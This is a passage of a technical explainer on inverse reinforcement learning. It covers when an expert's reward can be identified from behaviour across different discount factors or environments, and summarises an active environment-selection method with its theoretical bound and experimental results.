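For example, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose an expert earns 1 for each step in B and nothing in A. From either state, it chooses the action that leads to B with a probability of 71%. A second expert earns nothing for being in either state, but gets 0.9 immediately for choosing "switch" in A or "stay" in B. It chooses the same actions with the same probabilities, so an observer cannot tell whether an expert is rewarded for the action itself or for the state it leads to.

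A second discount factor separates the two experts. With γ = 0.5, the first expert chooses B only 62% of the time, because the benefit of being in B comes one step later and is now discounted more heavily. The second expert receives its reward immediately, so it still chooses B 71% of the time. Reversing the buttons would also separate them, since the first expert would still head for B and the second would keep pressing the buttons that give it reward.

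Cao and colleagues prove the general result. If the same reward governs behaviour in two environments that differ sufficiently in discount factor or transition probabilities, the learner can recover it up to an added constant. The precise condition is that the two environments are value-distinguishing. This means that the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only if w or u is the same in every state. Here γ̃ and P̃ belong to the second environment. The two-state example meets the condition for any two different discount factors.

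Meeting the condition only narrowly is of little practical use. Cao and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated policies matter greatly when the underlying equations are poorly conditioned. To distinguish the two experts above by a difference of two standard errors, an observer would need about 230 choices at each of the discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, but about 390,000 at each if the factors were 0.9 and 0.89. It is also hard to find an expert who does the same task for the same reward at two discount factors, both known to the learner, and changing the environment is usually easier.

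A known deadline can replace the second environment if the reward does not change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. On the last step, the expert has no later choices to prepare for, so its behaviour reveals the immediate rewards. In the two-state example, two steps are enough.

One environment can also be enough when the reward depends only on the state, as in Abbeel and Ng's basic setting. With deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues require every pair of states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Both A and B are reachable from A, so the condition holds, and a 71% preference for B at γ = 0.9 implies that B is worth 1 more than A. The condition fails if, for example, the agent always alternates between morning and evening states.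 Raising every morning reward by 1 and lowering every evening reward by 1/γ would then leave behaviour unchanged.

Optimal experts reveal less than these randomised experts, because their choices do not show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin, Jiang and Singh in which a learner observes an expert in several well-chosen environments and identifies a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant. None of these results resolves the exit example, which depends on the constant. The rewards (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 0) differ only by a constant, but staying in A is worth 5 under the first and −5 under the second.

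### Choosing which environments to show the expert

A learner that can choose its environments could block the way to B, offer the exit and see whether the expert leaves. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) develop a rule for choosing the environments in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has a finite set of environments with the same states, actions and reward but different transition probabilities or starting states. In each round it picks one and receives one or more demonstrations there. The expert maximises reward plus entropy, with a known weight on the entropy, and the reward is linear in known features.

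An environment is informative about a combination of weights if a small change in that combination would change the expert's behaviour there. If behaviour would not change at all, no number of demonstrations in that environment can help. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Go through the environments in turn until the estimate of the weights is reasonably accurate.
2. In each later round, choose the environment that offers the most information about combinations of weights on which the learner has little so far, then update the estimate.

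Villin and colleagues measure success by the largest loss, over all the environments, from planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. With n rounds of m demonstrations each, they prove that this loss is at most of order

d* × d / (nm)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments together can reveal, and d* is an effective dimension that also reflects how much the expert's trajectories vary. The result requires that m is not too large and that the first phase uses at most half of the rounds. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase but not the rate afterwards, whereas the corresponding bound for simply taking turns grows with it.

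Their first experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, and the researchers then tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one version the ten environments were about equally different, and in the other some were much more alike than others. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. Environment design is an earlier method that picks environments where the current reward estimate is expected to do worst.

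| Method | Training environments | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | Chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | Chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert's actions | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
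| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Learning a reward in a single environment and replanning in each new one did worse than copying the expert's actions and ignoring the change of environment. This counts against the claim that a reward is the transferable description of a task. In the evenly diverse set of environments, most of the improvement came from seeing more than one environment, and choosing them carefully added little. Choice mattered more in the unevenly diverse set, where cycling through the environments wastes demonstrations on ones that resemble each other.

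The second test used 100 random mazes with three goal squares of unknown value. Active choice without the first phase reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The active-choice rule often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls block all the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, and the learner can infer that the reachable squares are all worth the same.

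The version that did best in both tests skips the first phase, so the guarantee does not cover it. Villin and colleagues could not compute how long that phase should last and set it to a third of the demonstrations. Their experts were simulations that followed the assumed model exactly, in environments small enough to solve without approximation. People may fit the model much less well.

They also prove a bound for environments outside the set, with an extra term for anything that the training environments cannot reveal. This term does not shrink with more demonstrations. For example, if a learner observed the expert only in environments without an exit, any number of demonstrations from them would not show whether to leave A.
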